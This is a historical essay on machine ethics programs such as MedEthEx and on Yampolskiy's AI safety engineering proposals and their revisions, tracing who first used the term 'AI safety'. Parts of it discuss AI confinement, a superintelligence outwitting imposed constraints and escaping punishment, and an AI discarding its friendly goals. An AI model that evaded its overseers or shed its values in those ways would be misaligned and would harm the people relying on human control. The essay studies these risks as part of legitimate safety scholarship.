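Wallach and Allen developed these ideas in *Moral Machines* (2009), the field's most influential book. They rated machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. Machines low on both have "operational morality", which means their designers and users fully control the moral significance of what they do. Machines with "functional morality" can assess some of the moral aspects of their own actions. Wallach and Allen argued that machines were gaining autonomy anyway, so engineers should make them more morally sensitive at the same time. Someone who accepted that growing autonomy was dangerous could equally conclude that engineers should limit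 it.

### The Andersons' medical adviser

The Andersons' first ethics program, Jeremy, was a purely top-down system named after Jeremy Bentham. For each possible action, the user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure every affected person would feel, from 2 to −2, and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. If an action was very likely to please one person greatly and somewhat likely to displease another slightly, it would score (2 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.5) = 1.1. The Andersons rejected the underlying theory because it could justify killing one person to save five.

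Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe its successor, MedEthEx, which balances several duties. It handles a single dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties matter:

- Nonmaleficence: avoid harm to the patient.
- Beneficence: improve the patient's quality of life.
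- Respect for autonomy: let patients make their own decisions. A refusal is "fully autonomous" if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

Each of the two options gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program learned from four cases on which the team believed ethicists agreed. The numbers below are the score for accepting the refusal minus the score for trying again.

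| What the patient refuses, and why | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of long-held religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| A drug that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
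| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It began with the assumption that any action is better than any other, which is obviously too broad. It then added conditions until the rule accepted all four right answers and rejected the same four pairs with the actions swapped. If N, B and A are the first action's advantage over the second in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the finished rule prefers the first action when at least one of these holds:

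1. A ≥ 3
2. N ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
3. N ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
4. B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

In words, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any avoidable harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit.

Suppose another patient refuses the same life-saving antibiotic because of a false rumour that it is poisonous. Trying again now has an advantage of 4 in both nonmaleficence and beneficence, and a disadvantage of 2 in autonomy. This meets the third condition, so MedEthEx would recommend trying again. When the medical facts are the same but the patient refuses on religious grounds, it recommends accepting his decision, even though he will probably die.

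The Andersons reported that the rule also gave the right answer in the other 14 possible cases, but this was an easy test. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are only 18 cases in all. In 12 of the 14, the right option has at least as strong an advantage on every duty as it had in one of the training cases, so the answer follows from that case. The training cases don't determine the answer in the other two, where a refusal that isn't fully autonomous threatens some harm but no loss of benefit.

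MedEthEx also leaves much of the difficult judgement to people. Its questions guide the user, but somebody still has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and a user who lied could get any answer they wanted. Anderson and colleagues began with an adviser partly because the public would accept it more easily and partly because it could pass the hardest decisions back to a human.

The Andersons then used the rule in EthEl, an autonomous system for elderly patients. A doctor enters when a dose is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. As the hours pass, the scores for harm and lost benefit rise until the rule calls for a reminder. If the patient ignores the reminders, the scores eventually rise enough for EthEl to notify the doctor.

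### The moral Turing test

MedEthEx's right answers came from published cases and from the team's own ethicist, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the program is ethical. Allen, Varner and Zinser had considered in 2000 how to judge such a machine when people disagree about ethics. In the simplest version of their moral Turing test, a judge discusses morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. This rewards skill in talking about morality, so they also described a comparative test based on actions. The judge reads paired descriptions of a human's and a machine's actions and picks the less moral one in each pair. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it significantly more often than the human.

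Allen, Varner and Zinser had doubts about this version too. People often behave badly, so a machine that behaves no worse may still do a lot of harm. The public is also likely to be less tolerant of harmful decisions made by a machine than of those made by a person.

The Andersons proposed comparing machines with ethicists instead. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* that five ethicists later judged decisions by GenEth, a successor to MedEthEx, and agreed with between 75 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the subject. They disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, which was the dilemma MedEthEx addressed. The Andersons had chosen medical ethics partly because they expected experts to agree about it.

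A language model has since done well on a version of the test. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults read moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing their source, and rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure. The participants could tell the two sets apart more often than chance, possibly because they recognized GPT-4's evaluations by their higher quality. But the test compared written judgements, and a program that writes good judgements may still behave badly.

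### Critics within the field

In a 2008 conference paper, "Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI", the computer scientist Drew McDermott distinguished reasoning about ethics from making ethical decisions. MedEthEx does the first. McDermott argued that making ethical decisions requires an agent to know what it is like for its own interests to conflict with what is right, and a program with no interests of its own can't face that conflict. Moor had seen the absence of temptation as an advantage, since it might make robots "more like angels". Moor's view seems more useful for preventing harm, because a patient gains nothing if the machine has to resist temptation before it gives good advice.

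In "A Challenge for Machine Ethics" (2009), the philosopher Ryan Tonkens asked whether a moral theory would permit anyone to build a machine that follows it, using Kant's theory as his test case. A Kantian moral agent is free, and others must never treat it merely as a means to their own ends. A machine that can't help obeying the moral law isn't free, and designers who built a free one would still have created it to serve their purposes. Tonkens concluded that building a Kantian machine would violate Kantian ethics. His argument applies only to machines that would be moral agents in Kant's full sense, so it doesn't count against a program like MedEthEx.

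Some critics say that the machines built so far are not ethical at all, only "safety plus". Winfield and colleagues reply that someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole keeps the child safe but also acts morally, because of the intention behind the act. They admit that robots have no intentions and say that the relevant intentions are the designers'. By that standard, though, a fence around the hole would be ethical too, and Moor's implicit and explicit agents would hardly differ.

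### How much was built and tested

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) searched eight databases, followed up related work and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. The count overstates how many existed, because a paper only had to describe a system in enough detail for someone to build it. The survey left out Friendly AI as too theoretical and wrongly credited Yampolskiy with inventing the term.

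Tolmeijer and colleagues also explain that these systems are hard to test because there is no agreed measure of whether a machine has acted morally. Researchers could check a machine's decisions against the law or against the decisions of experts or ordinary people, or they could prove that it obeys its rules. Some evaluations consisted only of a few example scenarios.

In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots and AI systems, including GenEth. All five took place in constrained laboratory settings and were far from practical use. The papers describing them date from 2014 or later, although by 2010 the Andersons had programmed a small humanoid robot to decide when to remind patients about their medicine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had earlier proposed an "ethical governor" to block a robot's unethical actions, but hadn't tested it on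 a real robot. In 2011, therefore, researchers had very little evidence about whether explicit moral reasoning made a machine safer than good design alone.

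## The 2011 proposal for AI safety engineering and the replies to it

At the Thessaloniki conference in October 2011, Yampolskiy argued that engineers should make machines safe without giving them any moral judgement. He had superintelligent systems in mind, although he had spent the previous years identifying game bots, avatars and chatbots. He has since explained this shift in subject several times, and his explanation has changed.

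### From poker bots to superintelligence

Nowak's 2012 account of the poker story ends with chatbot detection. Yampolskiy reposted it on his own blog a day later, so he presumably thought it fair. By 2024, when he spoke to UofL News, the same story led to AI safety. He told it again in April 2026 on the podcast Triggernometry (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He said he first worried that bots would collude, cheat players or steal computing infrastructure, "obviously nothing like what we're talking about today". Detection methods didn't always keep up as the bots improved, and when "we took it to extreme, to human level and beyond", he found that there was no safety at all.

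These accounts are compatible, since an interest in bots could lead to both subjects. But the later versions include little about the hardest step, from programs that play cards to machines that can do everything. The most likely source of the idea of such machines is the Singularity Institute, where Yampolskiy was a fellow the year before the paper. He became a research adviser to the institute in 2012, according to his statement for the Future of Life Institute.

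By 2011 Yampolskiy also knew the institute's literature well. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), a second paper from the same conference, reviewed proposals for dealing with superintelligence by Yudkowsky, Hibbard, Goertzel, Vinge and many others. The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense. A machine told to make everyone happy might kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy, or use surgery to fix a permanent smile on every face. Yudkowsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis illustrates the same worry.

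The reference list of the safety engineering paper gives the poker story less support than it first seems to. Ten of its 49 entries are Yampolskiy's own work on biometrics: six on avatars, three on recognising bots and other programs, and one on chatbots' writing style. An eleventh is his article on confinement. But he cites the ten biometrics entries in a single sentence, where he suggests that artimetrics could help to train the experts who would oversee a superintelligent AI in confinement. He treats confinement as a computer security problem. The word "poker" doesn't appear in the paper. He relies on writers such as Eric Drexler, Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers for the dangers of superintelligence, and he thinks advocacy by organisations like the Singularity Institute might explain why the topic is reaching mainstream publications.

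### The case against machine ethics

Yampolskiy complained that a boom in machine ethics had produced little except philosophy. Most papers, he wrote, only repeated that machines needed ethics and argued about whether to give them Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish principles. The Andersons' medical adviser, a working program, was an exception. Yampolskiy's own paper also contains no program, experiment or proof.

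His argument against the whole approach runs as follows:

1. Ethical norms are not universal.
2. So nobody can choose a "correct" moral code that would satisfy humanity as a whole.
3. Designers might try instead to build a machine that behaves as morally as a person, which is what the moral Turing test measures. But people sometimes act immorally, and this would be unacceptable in a machine.
4. So machines shouldn't be what Moor called full ethical agents. They should be "inherently safe and law abiding".

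The second premise follows from the first only if a machine needs a code that covers everything. The Andersons' programs work on narrow questions where they expected ethicists to agree. They defended this policy in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight people who work on or write about machine ethics answered the field's critics, mostly in separate replies. The Andersons wrote that it may be best to leave a decision to a human when people don't agree about the ethics. This answers Yampolskiy in the case of a machine that reminds patients to take their medicine, but not in the case of a superintelligence, whose decisions could affect everyone.

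Delphi, a language model from 2021, was a later attempt to do without a moral code by learning from large numbers of people. It gives a moral verdict on any situation a user describes. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) examined how Jiang and colleagues had trained it. Much of the material came from Reddit, and the paid workers who labelled it were, as far as anyone had recorded, overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. Delphi also mixed up different kinds of "should". For example, it answered "It's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise rather than immoral.

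Talat and colleagues' main objection would apply even to a perfectly representative sample. People form and revise their ethics through argument, so an average of their opinions at one moment can't replace that process. Conflicting answers are useful in a survey of what people believe, but a machine that has to give one verdict must reject some of them. This supports Yampolskiy's second premise, but it is also a problem for any fixed set of values built into a machine, including the kind he proposed a year or so later.

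Yampolskiy took the third premise from the doubts that Allen, Varner and Zinser, themselves machine ethicists, had about their own test. Those doubts are a good reason to reject human behaviour as the standard. But machine ethicists can aim higher. The Andersons, for example, want their machines to be incapable of acting unethically.

### Law instead of morality

Yampolskiy supported the "law abiding" part of his conclusion with a long quotation from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson argued that as long as robots are not much more capable than people, the two can trade under a law they both accept, and people needn't care much what the robots want. Once robots are far more capable, he argued, people will be like someone choosing a country to retire in. They won't have useful skills to offer, so they will need the inhabitants to respect their property.

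Laws vary from place to place, as morals do, but in practice this is less of a problem for law because each law applies within a territory and courts settle disputes about it. A driverless car can obey one traffic code in France and another in Britain without anyone deciding which is correct. Legislatures can also change laws after public argument, a means of revision that Talat and colleagues found missing from Delphi. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' article, took a similar view of driverless cars. He thought that when any choice would seem wrong to someone, the car should be programmed to obey the law without doing any moral reasoning of its own.

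Two other objections are harder to answer. First, the law permits a great deal of harm, partly because lawmakers rely on people's consciences and fear of disgrace to prevent it. Second, the law depends on words such as "reasonable" and "negligent", which judges and juries interpret using their sense of what people owe one another. To apply these words well, a machine would need some of the moral understanding that Yampolskiy wanted to leave out. If it applied them badly, it might look for loopholes as a lawyer would, as Hibbard warned.

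### What was already in machine ethics

Yampolskiy concludes by rejecting full ethical agents, but Moor hadn't wanted anyone to build those yet either. Yampolskiy doesn't consider the explicit agents that Moor recommended before turning to safe machines, so the only objection he gives that would apply to a program like MedEthEx is his general point about disagreement.

Moor's concept of implicit agents also already covered much of the positive proposal. Adam Poulsen wrote in the 2019 article that a robot that is safe by design is simply what machine ethicists call an implicit ethical agent. Alan Winfield, another contributor, called implicit agents "not only inevitable but a good thing". On this view, Yampolskiy had renamed one branch of machine ethics.

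That is a fair description of his proposal for ordinary machines. But Yampolskiy wanted safeguards that would still work after a machine had redesigned itself thousands of times. Moor's classification doesn't explain how to build them, and his cash machine stays as its engineers built it.

Yampolskiy's text is also milder than his subtitle, "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". He asked for philosophical discussion to be "supplemented" by scientific work, and wanted AI safety engineers to know the latest developments in machine ethics.

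### Is safety enough?

Seven years later, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) made a similar case for safe machines without mentioning superintelligence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, both researchers at Delft University of Technology, pointed out that people already live with plenty of dangerous technology. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and nobody uses a chainsaw in a daycare centre. Engineers deal with these dangers by adding safety features or limiting where people can use the product. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins said machine ethicists were the first to suggest moral reasoning as the answer to a safety problem.

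They then gave machine ethicists a choice. If the purpose of a moral machine is to prevent harm, its makers should call it safe and drop the word "moral", which invites people to believe that the machine cares about them. If the machine is supposed to do more than that, its makers should explain what. Ethics deals with rights, freedom and competing ideas of a good life, and "cannot be reduced" to safety and security. Until someone gave better reasons for building moral machines, van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted commercial development to stop. (Winfield replied that it hadn't started.)

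The Andersons agreed that ethics is more than preventing harm and said this was why safety features aren't enough. Their example was a robot looking after a young child who runs towards the road as a car speeds past. The robot should push the child over, causing a small harm to prevent a terrible one. A crude rule such as "never push anyone" would wrongly forbid this. But a safety engineer could tell the robot to minimise expected injury, and it would then push the child without needing any principle beyond safety.

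Poulsen's example of an electric wheelchair is better, because safety competes with the user's independence. Sensors stop the wheelchair before it hits anything, but the user is impatient and wants to steer, which adds some risk. Poulsen would have the wheelchair hand over the controls and take them back if the user is about to hit something. Someone has to decide how much independence is worth how much risk, and a collision sensor can't make that decision. The wheelchair doesn't necessarily have to make it either, because the manufacturer, the user or a nurse could set the level in advance, as they would with the speed limit on an ordinary powered wheelchair.

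The disagreement is sharper over machines that act too fast, or in too many different situations, for people to make these choices beforehand. In his 2011 paper, Yampolskiy held that a machine should never make any "non-trivial ethical or moral judgment concerning people". Fabio Fossa, another of the eight, objected that driving already involves such judgements. People can ban self-driving cars, ignore the moral side of driving, or build cars that take account of it, but they can't expect a passenger to step in during the last half-second.

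Van Wynsberghe and Robbins instead proposed restricting the setting in which a machine operates. Nobody can predict what DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo will play next, but this is harmless because it can only play Go. Erica Neely, also writing in the 2019 article, replied that an artificial general intelligence couldn't be restricted in this way because it would meet all kinds of situations, including moral ones, and would probably need moral reasoning to deal with them.

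Yampolskiy agrees with Neely that a general machine is hard to test. On a September 2026 episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, he contrasted a program that books flights with one that does new physics. A tester can check that the first never books a departure later than the traveller needs to arrive, but nobody can list such checks for inventions that don't exist yet. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody should build a general machine, whereas Neely's conclusion is that it will need morality.

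### Staying safe through a thousand redesigns

In 2011 Yampolskiy still hoped for a technical solution. His "grand challenge" was to develop safety mechanisms for machines that design their own successors. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. Gordon had done something similar, but only for small plans.

A simple calculation shows why he asked for proof instead of a good safety record. Suppose each redesign keeps the system safe with probability *p*. The share of lineages (chains of successive designs) that are still safe after *n* redesigns is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.999 and *n* = 1,000,

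0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 37 per cent of lineages are still safe, even though each redesign had only one chance in a thousand of going wrong. After 5,000 redesigns the figure is about 0.7 per cent. To keep 99 per cent of lineages safe through 1,000 redesigns, the risk at each one would have to be about one in 100,000.

The calculation assumes that redesigns succeed or fail independently, with the same odds every time, and that an unsafe machine never designs a safe successor. Real redesigns would probably not be independent. If the only danger were a flaw that appears at the first redesign in one lineage out of a thousand, 99.9 per cent of lineages would stay safe through every redesign. If each machine were more complex than the last and therefore harder to check, the odds would get worse. Doubling the risk to 0.002 for the second 500 redesigns, for example, cuts the share of safe lineages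 to about 22 per cent.

A valid proof could in principle reduce the risk at each step to zero, but only for the property it covers. Someone would have to define "safe" precisely enough for a computer to check, and that definition would have to settle some of the moral questions Yampolskiy wanted engineers to avoid. A rule such as "never kill a person" is easier to agree on than a complete moral code, but a machine could obey it and still imprison everyone.

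Yampolskiy described other objections himself. Errors multiply as systems become more complex, and a single bug in a self-improving system would destroy the guarantee. A hardware fault could introduce such a bug after the design was finished. He didn't answer these objections, and his next section argued for restricting the research.

### Review boards for AI research

Yampolskiy called research on artificial general intelligence unethical for two reasons. Machines that could outcompete people at everything would make humanity unnecessary, which would put it at risk of extinction. The machines might also be conscious, in which case experiments could make them suffer. He compared the research to human cloning and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which governments had banned or restricted.

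He proposed boards of AI experts, similar to those that review medical studies, to examine every research proposal. Work on limited tasks, such as sorting mail or checking spelling, could go ahead, but work that might lead to uncontrolled general intelligence could lose its funding or face a partial or complete ban. Research on safety and control might be exempt.

A board would find it hard to tell the two kinds of research apart in advance. Today's general-purpose language models grew out of work on predicting text, which a board in 2011 might well have classed with spellchecking. Yampolskiy and a co-author later defended the idea, pointing out that university review boards had changed how scientists experiment on people, despite limited powers of enforcement. They also cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA that most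 have followed since. But university boards have influence over researchers who need their approval, which a company with its own money doesn't need. Hibbard had expected companies and governments to build the most powerful systems.

### Robot rights

Yampolskiy's answer to whether machines should have rights was "a definite 'no'". He wrote that machines should be "inferior by design" and expendable because they can't feel pain or, less controversially, because engineers can design them not to feel anything. He also feared that giving machines any rights would lead to giving them the vote. Software is easy to copy, so they could soon outnumber human voters.

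This doesn't fit well with his case against AGI research, which depends partly on the possibility that such machines would suffer. That reason disappears if machines can't feel pain, and any machines that can feel it have at least one strong claim to protection. The two sections are consistent only on his weaker version, in which machines could feel pain but engineers make sure that they don't. Protecting machines also doesn't have to lead to letting them vote, just as laws against animal cruelty in many countries haven't led to votes for animals.

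### The revision with Joshua Fox

Yampolskiy soon changed several of these positions. He expanded the paper with Joshua Fox, a research associate at the Singularity Institute (a different person from John Fox, who built the medical systems). The expanded paper, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, kept the name of the field and much of the wording but moved closer to Yudkowsky's view.

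| Question | The 2011 paper | Yampolskiy and Fox |
|---|---|---|
| What would make a superintelligence safe? | Being inherently safe and law-abiding | Having human-friendly values and provably keeping them |
| Can law keep the peace? | Yes, as Hanson argued | Perhaps near human level, but not far above it |
| Is AGI research unethical? | Yes, with a possible exception for work on safety | Yes, unless careful safety design comes first |
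| May machines make moral judgements about people? | Never, if the judgement is non-trivial | Only if people are confident that they truly share the judgement |
| Should machines have rights? | No | No, unless they have the features that give humans moral status |

Yampolskiy and Fox now rejected Hanson's argument about the distant future. People obey the law partly because they fear punishment and gain from cooperating. An AI far more powerful than the state could avoid detection, resist punishment and do without anything people had to trade. Rules built into the AI would fail too, because it could probably outwit any constraint people imposed. The AI therefore had to "want to cooperate" from the beginning.

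They didn't expect intelligence to produce this wish by itself. AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, can pursue any goal its designer specifies, and only a tiny fraction of possible goals favour human welfare. A single good value wouldn't be enough either, because a machine that cared only about happiness might wire people's brains for constant pleasure. The machine's goals would have to include everything that people value.

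They thought that a machine with the right goals would help to protect those goals. They borrowed an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want to kill anyone and knows that he probably would after taking it. Similarly, an AI that valued human welfare would avoid redesigning itself into one that didn't.

A machine might still be unable to prove that a redesign of itself was safe. Yampolskiy and Fox cited Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose a machine is designing a successor that takes an action only after proving it safe. To approve the successor, the machine has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the machine would have to prove this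 about its own system, which the theorem rules out. Yampolskiy and Fox said only that this "may" make such proofs impossible, and mentioned tentative efforts to find a way round the problem.

In the revised proposal, Yampolskiy and Fox also repeated the first premise of the 2011 paper, that no single moral code could satisfy all of humanity. They added that nobody could choose one person's or one culture's values for everyone. Yet they wanted a machine whose goals reflected human values as a whole, which they described as a complex and inconsistent mixture, and they didn't explain how to turn that mixture into a goal. Their proposal therefore faced the same problem of moral disagreement that Yampolskiy had used as an argument against machine ethics.

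The 2011 paper ended with Samuel Butler's 1863 call to destroy every machine. The new version instead used a gentler passage from the same article, in which Butler predicted that people would become "the inferior race". Both versions quoted the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski's warning that people might drift into depending on machines they could no longer switch off, but in the new one Yampolskiy and Fox disagreed with him. They pointed out that people already depend on modern farming and public health systems and don't fear them, because these systems exist to serve human needs. For Yampolskiy and Fox, the risk was extinction by machines with the wrong goals.

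Yampolskiy and Fox also made the clearest connection between artimetrics and the danger from advanced AI. Artimetrics researchers work against opponents who disguise their software, and Yampolskiy and Fox regarded some malware as among the most powerful AI of the time. If researchers kept improving their methods as these opponents improved, the methods might eventually work on much more powerful AIs, even superintelligence. But they would only help people recognise a dangerous machine, and Yampolskiy and Fox's main proposal was to give the machine the right values.

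### The 2013 interview

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Yampolskiy for MIRI and asked how safety engineering differed from machine ethics. Yampolskiy said that safety engineers treat an AI as a product and worry only about product liability, meaning whether it strictly follows its formal specification. He gave the example of a military drone, which has to judge who deserves to die if it chooses its own targets, but not if it finds possible targets and waits for a person to decide. He said a machine with that kind of power over people would be an "immortal dictator", because nobody could punish it or take the power back.

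Muehlhauser thought the two approaches complemented each other. Safety engineering might be enough for limited systems, but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would need goals that matched what people want. Yampolskiy had written something similar with Fox, but he now replied that fully autonomous machines "can never be safe" and that every step towards Friendly AI was impossible. He argued that nobody can program human values because they are inconsistent and keep changing. Even if the values were fixed, he wrote, nobody could verify that a machine more intelligent than people would keep following them.

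He also argued that an intelligent machine would treat its friendliness as a bias and get rid of it. Many people grow up with serving God as their highest goal, he said, and some abandon it when they learn more. This contradicts the Gandhi argument in his article with Fox, which relied on the machine to defend its goals. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, said he had gone through that change but didn't think it applied to every kind of mind. He argued that a rational agent judges its beliefs and plans by its goals, so if human welfare is one of its basic goals, it has no reason to regard that goal as irrational. Humans, he said, aren't built that way and have "spaghetti code" instead.

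Muehlhauser conceded that even rational agents sometimes change their basic goals. Yampolskiy took this to mean that a friendly AI might become unfriendly, and said that if so, he and Muehlhauser agreed completely. They still disagreed about how much risk to accept. Yampolskiy objected that the best anyone could achieve was a probably safe system. Muehlhauser wanted to know whether the risk could be small enough to justify running the machine, especially if other people were about to run more dangerous ones.

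Yampolskiy didn't think a ban was the answer either. He expected hardware to keep getting cheaper until a small team could build an AI in a garage, and said that imposing the restrictions of the Amish or North Korea on everyone was "neither practical nor desirable". When Muehlhauser asked whether this left no winning options, Yampolskiy said it did. He thought safety engineering, which he had presented two years earlier as a new science, would at best delay the problem.

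His account of when he reached this conclusion has also changed. In 2026 he told The Great Simplification that it had taken him "almost a decade" to realise that he wasn't going to control superintelligent machines. But he had stated the conclusion by 2013, in the interview with Muehlhauser, only five years after his doctorate and two years after the Thessaloniki paper. He may have meant the time he needed to work through the technical arguments. He also tells the poker story from memory, so its dates may be no more reliable.

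By then he had also changed his mind about a ban. In 2024 he told UofL News that nobody should develop general superintelligence until someone could prove that a safety mechanism would work at any level of intelligence, a condition close to his 2011 challenge. By September 2026 he wanted a permanent ban. He compared looking for such a mechanism to looking for a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to avoid every mistake, whatever happened to the system. He still wanted narrow AI to keep curing diseases, so this ban is narrower than the one he rejected in 2013. It may also be easier to enforce than he expected then, because he now thinks that only the United States and China can build the most advanced systems.

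## Who first used the term "AI safety"

Yampolskiy has abandoned much of what he proposed in Thessaloniki, but he still gets the credit for the term "AI safety", and that credit rests on the Thessaloniki paper. Dictionary editors check such claims by looking for the earliest dated quotation and working out what the writer meant by the words. Here "coined" could refer to any of four achievements:

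- writing "AI" and "safety" side by side
- using "AI safety" as the name of a subject, like "road safety" or "food safety"
- proposing a field of research under that name
- getting other people to adopt the name

Because "AI" and "safety" are so easy to combine, several people could have coined the term independently. An early use is therefore weak evidence of influence. A researcher could also found a field under a name that others had already used in passing.

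### The wording of the 2011 paper

Yampolskiy spoke in October 2011, but the Springer volume has a copyright date of 2013. The printed paper cites work from conferences in late October and December 2011, so he may have revised it after his talk. Strictly, then, the wording can be dated only to 2013. Dating it to October 2011 instead would make no difference here, because the rival examples are older than that too.

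The credit comes from a sentence in which Yampolskiy announces "a new field we will term 'AI Safety Engineering.'" The capitals, the quotation marks and the words "we will term" mark it as a new name. He doesn't mark "AI safety" as new in this way, although he uses it five times without "engineering" or "engineers" after it. Three of these are "AI safety research" and one is "issues of AI safety and ethics". In the fifth, he writes that "the topic of AI safety has slowly started to appear in mainstream publications", perhaps because of the Singularity Institute's advocacy.

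A topic can be older than its name, so Yampolskiy could have written that even about a term he had just invented. A historian can say that Charles Babbage worked on computer science without implying that Babbage called it that. The publications Yampolskiy had in mind were about robot ethics, machine ethics and "cyborg ethics", and none of their titles contains "AI safety". He also described sealing a superintelligent machine in its hardware as a common theme in AI safety research, and traced the idea to a 1986 book by Drexler. So he was applying the phrase to work that had been called something else, which is a kind of naming, even though he didn't present it as such.

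Safety engineering was already an established discipline, so "AI safety engineering" most naturally means safety engineering applied to AI, rather than the engineering side of something called AI safety. The abstract supports this reading, since it proposes "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents". When Yampolskiy reused the passage in a 2015 book chapter, he spelled the name out as "artificial intelligence (AI) safety engineering" and changed "we" to "I". He still claimed only the longer phrase, and he kept the remark about a common theme in AI safety research.

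### Earlier uses around the Singularity Institute

Yampolskiy cited one of the institute's own papers as an example of its advocacy. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) listed what the institute had to build on, including "seed research about catastrophic AI risks and AI safety technologies". If that wording is original, the phrase "AI safety" appeared in a document that Yampolskiy had read before he finished his own paper.

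Somebody edited the document after 2010 and may have changed the wording as well as the layout. The current edition contains the name MIRI, which the institute adopted in 2013, and one of its references has an access date of May 2012. Yampolskiy's reference list dates the paper to 2011. The phrase "AI safety technologies" is also ambiguous. It could mean technologies for AI safety, or safety technologies for AI, in which case "AI safety" isn't a term in its own right. The paper's name for the institute's main approach is "Friendly AI".

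A better example comes from early 2011, when GiveWell, which evaluates charities, was interviewing people at the Singularity Institute (2011). Jasen Murray of the institute added comments to a document from the interview. Beside a passage about giving scientists the freedom to do research, he wrote: "I assume AI safety outreach is also significant goal." Here "AI safety" is the name of a subject, or at least a cause, because it is what the outreach is about. Murray didn't explain the term, and presumably expected his readers to understand it.

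This comment is undated, but the file name suggests February 2011. In another comment on the same document, Murray mentions that a fellowship programme "is ending at the end of March" and that the next will begin in June. He was therefore almost certainly writing at least six months before the Thessaloniki conference. The comment was private rather than published, but it shows that the phrase was already in use at the institute.

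The phrase also appears in public on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew partly out of Yudkowsky's writing. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* describes an evening's discussion at a "Rationality Minicamp" the week before, which would place it in about June 2011. The post argues that a hundred good papers in machine learning and computer science journals would persuade many more AI researchers to take safety seriously, at a total cost of $10 million, or about $100,000 each. It ends with a promise: "I will be thinking and writing about AI safety". Here the phrase stands on its own and plainly names a subject.

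The same post also refers to "AI research safety", so the vocabulary hadn't settled. But a commenter also used "AI safety", writing of "academic research into AI safety strategies". The post anticipates part of Yampolskiy's programme, although he called for specialised journals and conferences devoted to AI safety research, while the LessWrong author wanted to place papers in existing journals.

In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to the plan, and his objection may help to explain why the institute was slow to adopt "AI safety" as a name. He wrote that being "concerned about safety" was easy, because it took only "a look of grave concern". He saw "safety" as describing an attitude, and used "Friendly AI" for the technical problem of building a machine with the right goals, which a researcher who merely worried about safety might not be able to solve.

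Other people were dissatisfied with "Friendly AI". Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a record of a 10 May phone call and the emails that followed. Holden Karnofsky was a founder of GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, supported the institute. Tallinn spoke of "safe AGI", "safety-conscious research groups" and "safety research". Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, said that the framework of "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" was so vague that the concepts might not apply to what actually happened. His objection shows what an outsider found wrong with the term, though he didn't suggest a different one during the call. Five years later he was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

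AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence, took place in California in August 2011, two months before Thessaloniki. MIRI (2014) later released two talks from it, both based on joint work by Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. One was about "creating safe AGI". The other, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, dealt with machines that haven't yet learned the concepts needed to understand what their designers want, according to Shulman's abstract. "AGI safety" isn't quite "AI safety", and "AGI safety technique" has the same ambiguity as "AI safety technologies". But Salamon and Shulman used "safety" in the title of a conference talk for the same worry that Yampolskiy had, shortly before he did.

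All these examples come from people connected with the institute or from discussions about it. Salamon and Shulman co-wrote the 2010 paper, Murray worked at the institute, and the LessWrong author planned to donate to it. Yampolskiy could have picked up the phrase from his colleagues during his fellowship there, or introduced it to them in unrecorded conversations. The documents don't show which happened. They do show that by mid-2011 several people in one small community were using "AI safety" or something very close to it, and that none of them treated it as new.

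### "Safe AI" before 2010

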